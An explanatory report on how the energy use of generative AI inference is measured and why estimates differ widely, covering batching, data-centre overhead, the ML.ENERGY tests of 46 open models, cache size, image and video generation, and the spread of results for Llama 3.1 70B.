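# Measuring the energy and environmental footprint of generative AI in use

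## How electricity is assigned to one AI answer

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on computers in data centres and use electricity each time they answer a prompt. Engineers call this stage inference, to distinguish it from training, the much larger computation that produces the model. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). Users, companies and grid planners want to know how much energy one answer uses, but published estimates differ about a hundredfold, according to *TokWatt*, a database of such estimates (Bahi, 2026).

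Data centres meter the electricity used by chips, servers or whole buildings, not by single answers, so somebody has to decide how much of a reading belongs to each of the thousands of answers that the equipment produced over the same period.

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy, so the energy used is the power added up over time. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt-hour (Wh), or one watt drawn for an hour, equals 3,600 joules. A 10-watt bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour and about 0.8 Wh in five minutes. A chip can draw a lot of power but use little energy on a task if it finishes quickly.

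### Inside the server

A prompt arrives at a server that contains one or more accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's calculations. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, the TPU. They sit alongside a host computer with ordinary processors and memory. The model receives the text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word.

In the first stage, called prefill, the accelerator processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores the intermediate results in the key-value cache. Power is high because the accelerator's arithmetic units are fully busy, but the stage is short. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the accelerator fetches the model's parameters and the cache from memory, and it spends more time fetching than calculating.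 Power is lower than in prefill, but decode may take hundreds or thousands of these steps.

*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) measured the energy used to read a prompt and to write an answer separately, on an Nvidia A100 GPU with two small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). With efficient serving software and a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, writing one token took roughly 850 times as much energy as reading one. At 112,000 tokens, about the length of a book, the ratio was still about 750. One of the models read the longer prompt in 3.5 seconds using 1,005 joules (0.28 Wh). At that ratio, writing only 150 tokens would use the same amount of energy. But the GPU was handling one request at a time. The gap is probably a good deal smaller in a busy data centre, because processing several requests together saves the most energy during writing (decode).

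That sharing is called batching. If fifty users are each waiting for their next token, the accelerator can fetch the parameters once and use them for all fifty. In the usual form, continuous batching, the software adds a waiting request to the batch as soon as another one finishes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the effect on a server with two GPUs running a model of 27 billion parameters. When requests rose from one to sixteen per second, the server's power draw rose only 16%, from 1,185 to 1,375 watts, while its output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second. Energy per token fell from 2.96 joules to 0.92. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, report energy savings of three to five times from larger batches on data-centre GPUs. Larger batches make each user wait longer for each token, and a batch cannot grow further once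 the users' caches fill the chip's memory.

Luo and colleagues also measured the power used by the rest of the server. During a coding workload, the server averaged 1,406 watts, of which the two GPUs used 785, the host processors 333 and the memory 14. The remaining 274 watts went mostly to fans and power conversion losses, though the split between them is partly estimated. Across all their workloads, the GPUs accounted for 55 to 59% of the server's electricity, so measuring the GPUs alone would have missed more than two fifths. This server had two large host processors for only two GPUs, and the proportions will differ on other machines.

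### Idle machines and the building

Operators who want fast answers at peak traffic have to keep machines running that have little to do at other times, and they keep others on standby in case of failures. These machines still use electricity. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) found that one type of GPU drew about 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive, against 35 watts with nothing loaded. When the researchers replayed request patterns derived from OpenAI, Qwen and Microsoft Azure services on their own hardware, this loaded-but-inactive state accounted for between 7 and 65% of the GPUs' energy use, depending on the pattern. The replays used one model and a fixed number of GPUs. An operator who can switch machines off or move them to other jobs should waste less, so the range is better evidence that idle machines waste energy than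 of how much they usually waste.

Outside the server there is cooling, along with losses in the transformers and backup power systems that bring current to the racks. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which the industry group The Green Grid introduced in 2007:

PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy of its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.1 means that a data centre uses 0.1 Wh on overhead for every watt-hour of computing. The international standard for PUE, ISO's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2025), measures both quantities over twelve continuous months. It counts the fans inside server cabinets as computing equipment, so a PUE near 1 does not mean that nearly all the electricity goes into calculation. The ratio also does not depend on whether the computers are doing useful work. The standard forbids using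 PUE to compare different data centres because weather, backup arrangements and the load on the machines all affect it.

Estimates of AI energy often need a PUE for a building that nobody outside the company has metered. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and advisory body, surveyed operators and found an average PUE of 1.52 (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 2026), while new facilities routinely achieve 1.3 or lower. *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports an average of 1.36 when larger sites are given proportionally more weight. Using 1.52 for a large new AI site will therefore probably overstate its overhead.

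### A worked example

Suppose a server runs a single model and all its prompts are of similar length. In a busy hour it draws 7 kW and answers 30,000 prompts. In a quiet hour it draws 4 kW and answers 3,000. A spare server with the same model loaded draws 2 kW and answers no prompts. The data centre has a PUE of 1.1. These numbers are invented.

| | Busy hour | Quiet hour |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the working server | 7,000 Wh | 4,000 Wh |
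| Prompts answered | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Per prompt, working server only | 0.23 Wh | 1.33 Wh |
| Per prompt, with PUE of 1.1 | 0.26 Wh | 1.47 Wh |
| Per prompt, with spare server and PUE | 0.33 Wh | 2.20 Wh |

The quiet hour costs almost six times as much per prompt as the busy one, before any question of overhead arises. Between the top left figure per prompt and the bottom right one there is more than a factor of nine, and the model is the same throughout. (The PUE step is also rougher than it looks. It applies a yearly ratio to a single hour, and cooling equipment may not slow down in step with the servers.)

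Energy per prompt is a property of a deployment, meaning a model together with its hardware, serving software and traffic. Yang and Armour (2026) make the same point about energy per token in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. When they ran the same models on several hardware platforms, always fully loaded, energy use ranged from half to 2.2 times the reference value, but the models' ranking by energy use hardly changed. A test that runs every model under the same conditions can therefore rank models quite well, even if its watt-hour figures would be wrong for any other installation.

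### What a figure counts, and per what

The rows of the table differ in their measurement boundary, meaning the equipment and activities whose energy a figure includes. Bahi's database records five components for each estimate: accelerators, host, idle capacity, facility overhead and embodied impact, which is the impact of manufacturing the hardware, spread over its working life. Embodied impact matters mainly for carbon estimates, because making a chip emits carbon dioxide but does not add to the data centre's electricity use.

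Ostrovsky's estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Gemini assistant, excludes training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's control. Neither choice is wrong, but such figures differ partly because they count different things.

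Multiplying a narrow figure by a suitable factor, such as the PUE in the example, can bring it closer to a wide one. Bahi applies such factors throughout the database but warns that they cannot correct for utilisation, the share of the hardware's capacity doing useful work. These factors therefore cannot account for the difference between 0.23 Wh in the busy hour and 1.33 Wh in the quiet hour.

The other choice is the task unit, what the figure is per. It may be a token, a short answer, an image, or a whole job handed to an agent, a system that makes many model calls and uses tools to complete it. It may also be a reasoning answer, for which the model first writes a long chain of intermediate tokens. Luo and colleagues gave their model competition mathematics problems one at a time, with this extended reasoning switched on and then off. Energy per token was practically identical, at 29.8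 joules. Energy per problem was 87 Wh with reasoning and 50 Wh without, because the model wrote 75% more tokens. Someone comparing the two modes per token would see no difference at all. (Those 29.8 joules are also 32 times the 0.92 that the same server needed per token when it was batching sixteen requests a second, so the 87 Wh says little about what a busy commercial service would use.)

Even with the boundary and the unit settled, energy use varies between answers, so a single figure has to be some kind of average. If 90 out of 100 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and the other 10 use 5 Wh each, the median, or middle value, is 0.2 Wh. The mean is 0.68 Wh, because the ten heavy prompts use nearly three quarters of the energy. Elsworth and colleagues found a similar skew in Gemini's traffic, where a small share of prompts used a disproportionate amount of energy, and they chose the median as more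 representative of a typical prompt. It is, but with a skew like this, multiplying the median by the number of prompts underestimates the total. In the example, it gives 20 Wh instead of 68 Wh.

### Where the numbers come from

Bahi's database also sorts estimates by method, and three of its categories come up often. A measured figure comes from metering the equipment while it serves the workload. A modelled figure comes from assumptions about the hardware's power, its speed and how busy it is. A disclosed figure is stated by the operator without a method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published one for the average ChatGPT query in June 2025, but Elsworth and colleagues object that it can't be compared with other estimates because it has no stated boundary.

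Which of these methods is most trustworthy depends on the purpose. Metering a GPU at full load in a laboratory gives a reliable figure for that GPU at full load. An outsider's model of a commercial service may come closer to the energy a user's prompt uses if its assumptions are right, but outsiders usually cannot check them. Many figures combine metered chip energy with an assumed PUE.

A figure that is good enough for choosing between two models on the same server may be useless for deciding how large a grid connection a new data centre needs. Readers therefore need to know which comparisons and decisions a published figure can support.

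## How task, batch size and hardware change the result: tests of 46 open models

Anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model on a known GPU under a known load and measure the energy it uses. For *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this with 46 models. They used two generations of Nvidia data-centre GPU, the H100 and the newer B200, and varied the batch size and the number of GPUs, for a total of 1,858 configurations. Three of their seven tasks involve only text: ordinary conversation, graduate-level science problems and code completion. In two more, the model answers questions about an image or a video, and in the last two it generates an image or a video from a written prompt.

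The group publishes its results on a leaderboard, to which it added reasoning tasks and the B200 GPU in February 2026 (The ML.ENERGY Newsletter, *Release*, 2026). On some tasks, one open model uses 300 times as much energy as another, according to the University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026).

### The ML.ENERGY method

The tests follow a method that much of the same team had set out a year earlier. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, start from the difficulty that requests join and leave a busy server's batch at different times, so no stretch of the power reading belongs to any one of them. The team therefore sends the server a whole set of requests at once and waits until the batch has reached its maximum size. From then until the queue runs down, the server is in what they call the steady state, and only the energy and tokens from that period count:

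energy per answer = (GPU energy in steady state ÷ tokens written in steady state) × average tokens per answer

The measurement leaves out the start and end of the run, when the batch is smaller and each token uses more energy. The GPU also processes new prompts during the steady state, so the energy per generated token includes a share of that work. The calculation is simpler for images and videos because all the requests in a batch start and finish together. The energy per image or video is the batch's energy divided by the number of images or videos in the batch.

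The benchmark counts GPU energy only. Chung and colleagues (2025) give practical reasons for this: the same GPU is used in many different servers, software can read its built-in sensor (though the sensor's accuracy is a separate question), and GPUs account for 50 to 70% of the power provisioned in a data centre. Reading the sensor is much better than the common shortcut of multiplying the GPU's maximum rated power by the running time. That shortcut nearly always overestimates energy use, by a factor of 4.1 in the team's worst case, because a GPU draws well below its maximum power while generating text.

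### One model on two tasks

Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, can answer directly or after a long chain of reasoning. Chung and colleagues ran it on a single B200 GPU, with reasoning turned off for conversation and on for the science problems.

| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation | Problem solving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens | 11 |
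| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Energy per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Energy per token, largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per answer | 95 J (0.026 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) | 23 |

Answering a science problem uses 23 times as much energy as a reply in the conversation task, because the answer is 11 times as long and each token uses about twice as much energy. At the same batch size of 128, a token in the long answers uses 1.5 times as much energy. The rest of the doubling, a factor of about 1.4, comes from running the conversation task at a batch size of 512, which is not possible with the long answers.

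Both parts go back to the key-value cache, the store of intermediate results for every token so far. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size for one request:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The cache stores a key and a value for each token in every key-value head, and these heads are parallel units within each layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads of dimension 128, so at two bytes per number the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token. A 627-token answer would end up occupying 0.2 GB and a 7,035-token answer 2.3 GB, not counting the prompt. Every request in the batch needs its own cache, and all the caches must fit in the memory left free by the model's parameters. With very long prompts, the caches can need more memory than the parameters. According to *MosaicKV* (2026), eight requests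 of 128,000 tokens each on an 8-billion-parameter Llama need 128 GB, eight times as much as the parameters.

Long answers cost more even at an equal batch size because the GPU fetches the stored results of all earlier tokens again for each new one. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) counts these fetches. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of A tokens there are

A × P + A × (A − 1) ÷ 2

With a 100-token prompt, that makes about 259,000 fetches for the 627-token answer and 25.4 million for the 7,035-token one, which is 98 times as many for an answer 11 times as long. The energy per token rises only by the factor of 1.5 in the table, because the GPU also has to fetch and apply the model's parameters, which takes the same work for every token.

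Averaged over all the models, a science problem took 4,625 J (1.3 Wh) and a conversational answer 184 J (0.05 Wh), a ratio of 25. Some models, such as Llama 3.1, were tested only on the conversation task, so Qwen's ratio of 23 is the cleaner comparison, though it still compares everyday chat with very hard questions. When Luo and colleagues gave their model the same mathematics problems with reasoning on and off, the ratio was only about 1.7. Much of the factor of 23 is therefore probably due to the difficulty of the task, and switching on reasoning for an easy question should cause a smaller increase. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a modelling study by Microsoft researchers, also puts the increase for long reasoning at more than tenfold, for the same two reasons: more tokens and fewer requests served together.

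### Context length and the design of attention

Attention is the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones, and its design determines the size of the cache. In the original version, multi-head attention, every head stores its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention makes the cache several times smaller by having several heads share one set.

*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) compared multi-head and grouped-query attention in four small, older models on an Nvidia A100. When the prompt was lengthened from 128 to 1,800 tokens, the energy used per generated token rose by 17 to 18% in the two multi-head models and by 3 to 4% in the two grouped-query models. One of the grouped-query models also limits attention to a window of recent text.

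Those effects are small, but they were measured on a GPU serving one request at a time. Chkir and colleagues also ran batches of eight, where the same increase in prompt length multiplied the energy per token by about 2.5 in the multi-head models and raised it by 28% and 38% in the other two. This is probably because requests in a batch share the work of fetching the parameters, but each needs its own cache. The caches therefore account for a larger share of the energy as the batch grows. Tests that run one request at a time will underestimate how much attention design affects energy use on a busy server.

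Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, used measurements from much larger batches, of up to 1,024 requests, on an H100. Their 13 models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Qwen2 1.5B, in which six heads share each set of keys and values, wrote 49 tokens per joule on average. OPT 1.3B, a slightly smaller model with multi-head attention, managed 21. From these data they fitted a formula for the energy per written token:

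E = θ₁ × d² × L × (P ÷ A) + θ₂ × d × L × R × (P + A ÷ 2) + θ₀ + θ₃ × d × L

Here d is the width of the model's internal vectors, L is the number of layers, and R is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads, so R is 1 for multi-head attention and less for grouped-query attention. P and A are again the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and the θs are constants shared by all the models. The first term is the energy used to read the prompt, spread over the tokens of the answer. The second is the energy used to fetch the cache, whose average length while the model writes is the whole prompt plus half the answer. The rest is the fixed energy needed to compute one more token.

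The formula's predictions were off by 13% on average for models left out of the fitting. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, given a 512-token prompt and producing a 512-token answer, it predicts about 150 millijoules per token with multi-head attention and about 60 if seven heads share each set of keys and values. The tests used small models and texts of at most a few thousand tokens, so the formula's constants may not carry over to the largest systems, though the mechanism should.

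The first term falls as the answer gets longer and the second rises, so the energy per token has a minimum. The measured minimum was at short prompts with answers of 128 to 256 tokens. The worst combination, a long prompt with a short answer, needed about 33 times as much energy per written token. *SweetSpot* (2026) therefore disputes the assumption, built into most providers' per-token prices, that every written token takes the same amount of energy. For reasoning models, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues predict diminishing returns. As the limit on reasoning tokens rose fourfold, accuracy kept rising, but accuracy per joule peaked in the middle of the range and was up to 3.1 times lower at the ends.

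Single calls with longer contexts also show this faster-than-proportional growth in energy use. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the energy used by calls to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on a machine with Nvidia's GB10 chip, with contexts of up to 32,672 tokens. When the machine had cached nothing from earlier calls, the part of the energy that grows with the square of the context length reached about 830 J (0.23 Wh) at the longest context.

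### Batch size and model size

For a text of a given length, batch size usually affects energy use more than anything else the operator controls. A larger batch shares each fetch of the model's parameters among more requests. It also wastes less static power, which a GPU draws whenever it is switched on. If a job keeps only 60% of the GPU's arithmetic units busy, the static power of the other 40% is wasted while the job runs. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, the threefold to fivefold saving from larger batches levelled off once the GPU was fully busy. A small Qwen 3 coding model on one B200 reached that point at a batch size of about 512. DeepSeek R1, a far larger reasoning model running on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient when the batch filled their memory.

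Larger batches also slow down the answers, and the acceptable delay depends on the application. In Chung and colleagues' 2025 paper, a chatbot running Llama 3.1 8B has to produce at least ten tokens (about 7.5 words) a second, which is fast enough for most people to read along. Running at roughly that speed used 44% less energy per answer than the fastest configuration. A programmer who has to wait for the whole block of code may prefer the fastest configuration.

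Larger models generally use more energy per token because the GPU has more parameters to fetch and apply. Among the ordinary, or dense, Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, energy per token rises with size. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they contain many parallel sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Qwen 3 30B A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion per token, and on the science problems it used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter model.

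The inactive parameters still take up memory, though. Qwen 3 235B A22B activates 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense 32-billion-parameter model, but uses more energy per token because holding all 235 billion in memory takes several GPUs. Estimating a model's energy use from its size would require both its total and active parameter counts, and companies often publish neither for their commercial models.

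### Chips, number formats and the number of GPUs

Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 by setting a limit on the typical time between two tokens (50, 100 or 250 milliseconds) and taking each chip's lowest-energy configuration within that limit. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 text comparisons. The median saving was 35%, but the results ranged from 53% more energy to 82% less. The largest saving was with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on the science problems.

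The notable exceptions came at the strictest time limit. To answer within 50 milliseconds per token, one B200 running Qwen 3 30B A3B could handle a batch of only 64, while two H100s sharing the work handled 128 and used less energy per token. Chung and colleagues say the H100s used 53% less, but they probably mean that the B200 used 53% more, because a 53% reduction would mean the B200 used more than twice as much, which is outside their own range. The B200's median energy savings were smaller for generating images (15%) and videos (4%).

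The benefit of lower precision also depends on the load. Models normally store each parameter as a 16-bit number. An 8-bit version takes half the memory, and the newer GPUs can in theory calculate with it faster. But converting between the formats adds work, and when a batch has few requests, the GPU has too little to do to benefit from its higher speed.

| Batch size | 8-bit version used less energy in | Median change in energy | Range |
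|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 comparisons | +30% | +13% to +56% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% |

In one large Qwen coding model, the 8-bit version did worse at every batch size because the serving software could not yet divide its attention work evenly between GPUs. Some GPUs finished early and drew static power while the slowest caught up. A later software release could reverse this result on the same model and hardware.

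Spreading a model over more GPUs usually raises the energy used per token. At an unchanged batch size, adding B200s did so in every case and adding H100s in 93% of cases, because the chips have to exchange results and each has less to do. A second GPU can save energy when a model barely fits on one, because the extra memory allows larger batches. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B leaves so little room in the 80 GB of a single H100 that the batch cannot exceed 64. On two H100s the batch can reach 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token falls by 68%. A single B200 has 180 GB, enough for a batch of 3,072, so adding a second B200 only adds overhead.

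### Images and video

Questions about images and videos can take a lot of energy because the model must first convert the picture into tokens. In the Qwen 3 family, each output token took 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy with an image in the prompt as with text alone, and 1.3 to 15 times as much with a video. With the smallest of these models, the host processors prepared the pictures so slowly that the GPU was partly idle. The GPU-only boundary is least adequate here because it leaves out the energy those processors use.

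The image generators in these tests use diffusion. The model starts with random noise and removes it over many denoising steps, each a full pass through the model. Nearly all of this work is calculation, so the GPU runs close to its maximum power throughout. Chung and colleagues (2025) found that energy use rises in proportion to the number of steps, and that beyond some point extra steps make no difference most people could see.

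Energy per image varied twentyfold across the image models in Chung and colleagues' 2026 tests, and model size predicted it poorly. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion. Chung and colleagues attribute this largely to the number of denoising steps, which was 50 for Hunyuan-DiT and 28 for Stable Diffusion. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hunyuan-DiT ran less than twice as many steps and Stable Diffusion has more than five times as many parameters.

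A single video took 26 kJ to 1.16 MJ (7 to 322 Wh), ten to a hundred or more times the energy of an image. HunyuanVideo, which by default makes 129 frames at 720p, used the most. Wan 2.1 14B, which is about the same size but has a lower default resolution, used about a quarter as much, or roughly 80 Wh.

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, explain why resolution and length affect energy use so much. A video model divides the clip into tokens, whose number grows with height, width and frame count, and its attention step compares every token with every other. Doubling the frames therefore doubles the tokens and requires up to four times the computation. They varied one setting at a time in a small version of Wan 2.1 on an H100, and measured energy rose as they had predicted, with average errors of 7% for length and 12% for resolution. They had also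 predicted that energy would rise in proportion to the number of denoising steps, and the error there was 2%.

At their default settings, the seven models that Delavande and colleagues tested used from 0.115 to 360 Wh of GPU energy per video. AnimateDiff, which makes 16 small frames in four steps, used the least. Wan 2.1 14B used the most, though the same model used only about 80 Wh in Chung and colleagues' tests. Delavande and colleagues ran it at 720 × 1280 pixels, and Chung and colleagues at 480 × 832. The larger frame has 2.3 times as many pixels. If energy grew with the square of the pixel count, the larger video would use 5.3 times as much, and the actual ratio is about 4.5. The GPUs and software may also account for some of the difference, but resolution alone comes close to explaining it, so an energy figure for a Wan 2.1 video means little without the frame size.

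Better algorithms can also change these figures quickly. *Accelerating Video Diffusion via Training-Free Trajectory Routing* (2026) reports that moving part of the denoising from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 to the 1.3-billion-parameter version saved 54 Wh per video on an A100, or 49%.

### From a test GPU to a commercial service

If GPUs account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, the whole facility uses 1.4 to 2 times as much power as its GPUs. Qwen's 0.61 Wh for a science problem would then be roughly 0.9 to 1.2 Wh. The gap between GPU energy and total energy may be wider for video. *Measured from the feed* (2026) models text-to-video services in 2026 and estimates that each generation uses 24.4 Wh of GPU energy. The estimate rises to about 100 Wh if each video is assigned its share of the services' total electricity, which includes repeated retraining of the models.

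Assuming a steady load also makes the published figures low. Most come from the lowest-energy configuration and a queue that never runs empty, while a real service has quiet hours, spare machines and users who dislike waiting. But software keeps improving. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) describes a year in which software updates alone lowered the energy use of the same model on the same hardware, so a figure from early 2026 may already be too high for a well-run server.

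The method requires access to the GPUs, which outsiders don't have for the most widely used systems. According to the University of Michigan, only the companies themselves can run the software on their private models. Anyone else applying the results to ChatGPT or Gemini has to guess which open model is most similar. The tests also cover only Nvidia chips, and the team updates its list of models in large batches because renting the hardware is expensive.

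### Comparing two models

A claim that one model uses less energy than another is incomplete without the hardware, the task and the time limit for answers. Yang and Armour's rankings stayed nearly the same across hardware platforms, but their machines were always fully loaded. A time limit that keeps batches small can reverse the order. In Chung and colleagues' 2025 paper, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) uses less energy on an A100 than Phi-3 Small (7 billion) when batches are small, but Phi-3 Small becomes more efficient as batches grow. Phi-3 Mini has multi-head attention, so its cache takes up three times as much memory as Phi-3 Small's and its batches cannot grow as large.

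Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, show how the task and the way a model approaches it can have the same effect. They gave multiple-choice questions to two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When each answered with a single letter, the larger model used 35 to 65% more energy. When the smaller one reasoned step by step first, in up to 512 tokens, its energy use rose 120 to 150 times and it was still less accurate than the larger model. The increase is so large because the baseline was a one-token answer, but far less reasoning would be enough to make the smaller model use more energy than the larger one answering with a single letter.

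GPT-OSS 120B needs about three times as much energy per token on one H100 as on two. A rival model small enough to run just as efficiently on one could therefore use twice as much energy per token as GPT-OSS in a test on two H100s, but about a third less in a test on one.

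## Llama 3.1 70B: why benchmarks of one model disagree

Several groups have measured the energy use of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Four of their results range from 0.04 to 1.72 Wh per query, a factor of 43.

The highest of the four figures comes from AI Energy Score, a public rating scheme for AI models. Felipe Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, report it as an average over 1,000 queries. Elsworth and colleagues at Google cite two benchmark results for the model, about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kWh, without saying which benchmark produced which. The first works out to about 1.72 Wh per prompt, so it must be AI Energy Score's. The second, about 0.28 Wh, would then be an earlier result from the University of Michigan's ML.ENERGY benchmark. Oviedo and colleagues report 0.04 Wh for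 version 3.0 of that benchmark.

Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025) report the fourth result, 0.0835 Wh, in *From Prompts to Power*, a study of 155 model architectures on rented cloud GPUs. They tested Llama 3 70B, the version before 3.1, but the two have the same size and layout, so this should hardly matter.

Two further tests, both from the AI company Hugging Face, widen the range. *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they're energy-efficient!* (2025) reported up to 9.68 Wh per query with the model running on eight A100s. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) reported as little as 0.024 Wh on four H100s, about 400 times less.

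| Test | Wh per query | GPUs and precision | Requests at once | Prompts | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 4.91 to 9.68 | 8 A100s | Not stated | 100 from a public prompt collection | 25 to 100 tokens |
| AI Energy Score | 1.72 | H100s, 16-bit | 1 | Web, Wikipedia and chat text, 369 tokens on average | Probably 10 tokens |
| ML.ENERGY, earlier version | 0.28 | A100s or H100s | Batched | Not stated | Not stated |
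| Caravaca and colleagues | 0.084 | 4 H100s, 16-bit | Batched | 300 tokens each | 300 tokens |
| ML.ENERGY 3.0 | 0.04 | 4 H100s, 16-bit | Batched | Conversation | 361 tokens on average |
| Delavande and colleagues | 0.024 | 4 H100s, 16-bit | Batched | Polite chat messages, 200 to 4,000 tokens | Mostly 10 to 300 tokens |

AI Energy Score, ML.ENERGY, and Caravaca and colleagues count only GPU energy. Delavande and colleagues also count the energy used by the host's processors and memory, so measuring less hardware doesn't explain why their figure is the lowest.

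### The AI Energy Score

Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce lead the project. Luccioni had used a similar design in *Power Hungry Processing*, a study with Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at a conference in 2024. *Power Hungry Processing* measured the energy that 88 models used for 1,000 inferences on ten kinds of task. General-purpose generative models used far more energy than models built for a single task, even when the models were the same size.

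AI Energy Score turned this kind of test into a public leaderboard, with 166 models at launch, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. It has ten tasks, including text generation, summarisation, image generation and speech recognition. For each task, it draws 1,000 inputs in equal parts from three public datasets. Each model runs through the inputs ten times on H100s, one input at a time, and its score is the average GPU energy per 1,000 queries. Text generators fall into three size classes: up to 20 billion parameters, up to 66 billion, and larger models that need several H100s.

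Within each task and class, the project divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal slices. Models in the lowest slice get five stars and those in the highest get one. (The AI Energy Score documentation also describes the slices as fifths of the models, which is a different rule. With equal slices of energy, one very wasteful model could push nearly all the others up to five stars.)

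The AI Energy Score project plans to recalculate its star ratings every six months without retesting old models. The project assumes in its documentation that a model's energy use stays the same as long as the hardware, model and task do. But software updates alone have lowered models' energy use in the ML.ENERGY tests, so newer entries could gain an unfair advantage unless the project also freezes its software. Its leaderboard mixes results from February and December 2025. The December update covered 40 open models and found that reasoning took 30 times more energy on average, as Fortune (2025) reported.

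The length of the answers is the least certain part of the protocol. A Hugging Face configuration file forces the model to write exactly ten tokens, and records of several trial runs from October 2024, including one set up for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, show the same setting. Those trials used A100s, so they don't prove that the official H100 score also used ten-token answers. In one of the Hugging Face records, reading the prompts took about two thirds of the GPU energy, whereas chatbots usually use more energy writing answers than reading prompts.

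The leaderboard's scores for smaller models also suggest that the answers were very short. It lists Ministral 8B at about 21 Wh per 1,000 queries, or 0.02 Wh each. Caravaca and colleagues measured 0.28 Wh for a single 300-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, on the same type of GPU.

### From 1.72 Wh to 0.04 Wh

Batching, which means processing requests together so that they share the work of fetching the model's parameters, could account for the whole gap. Caravaca and colleagues ran 48 models with and without batching, using the same serving software, vLLM. Batching reduced the energy per prompt by a factor of 13 to 82, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 405B, spread over 16 GPUs, took 15.4 seconds and used 21.7 Wh to answer one prompt. It answered a batch of 100 prompts in 29.4 seconds using 60.4 Wh, or 0.6 Wh per prompt.

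They give no single-prompt figure for the 70-billion-parameter model. Among dense models of about 30 billion parameters or more, batching reduced energy use 25-fold to 61-fold. At those ratios, one 300-token answer from Llama 3 70B would take roughly 2 to 5 Wh without batching, so AI Energy Score's 1.72 Wh is not surprising for a test at batch size one.

Serving software also affects energy use, but its share is hard to isolate. Delavande and colleagues first ran Llama 3.1 8B with the standard Transformers library, one request at a time, and then on Hugging Face's dedicated server software with continuous batching. Energy per request fell from 0.12 to 0.0096 Wh, a factor of 12.5, but that drop reflects changes to both the software and the batching.

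They also report a hundredfold saving when requests arrive exactly 500 milliseconds apart. That would be 0.0011 Wh, or about 4 joules, per request. Yet they put the H100's idle draw at around 120 watts, or 60 joules every half second. The 4 joules must therefore exclude most of the energy the GPU draws between requests, which an operator would still be billed for.

At 16 bits, the 70 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 GB, so the model needs at least two H100s. Standard software often splits a model across GPUs by layer, so only one GPU works at a time on a single request while the others sit idle. This may be why AI Energy Score's figure for Llama 3.1 70B is 82 times its figure for Ministral 8B, although the model has only about nine times as many parameters. In Hugging Face's test on eight A100s, a 25-token answer took 4.91 Wh and a 100-token answer took only twice as much.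 Much of the energy used in that test evidently didn't depend on the length of the answer, so 1.72 Wh for ten tokens is believable.

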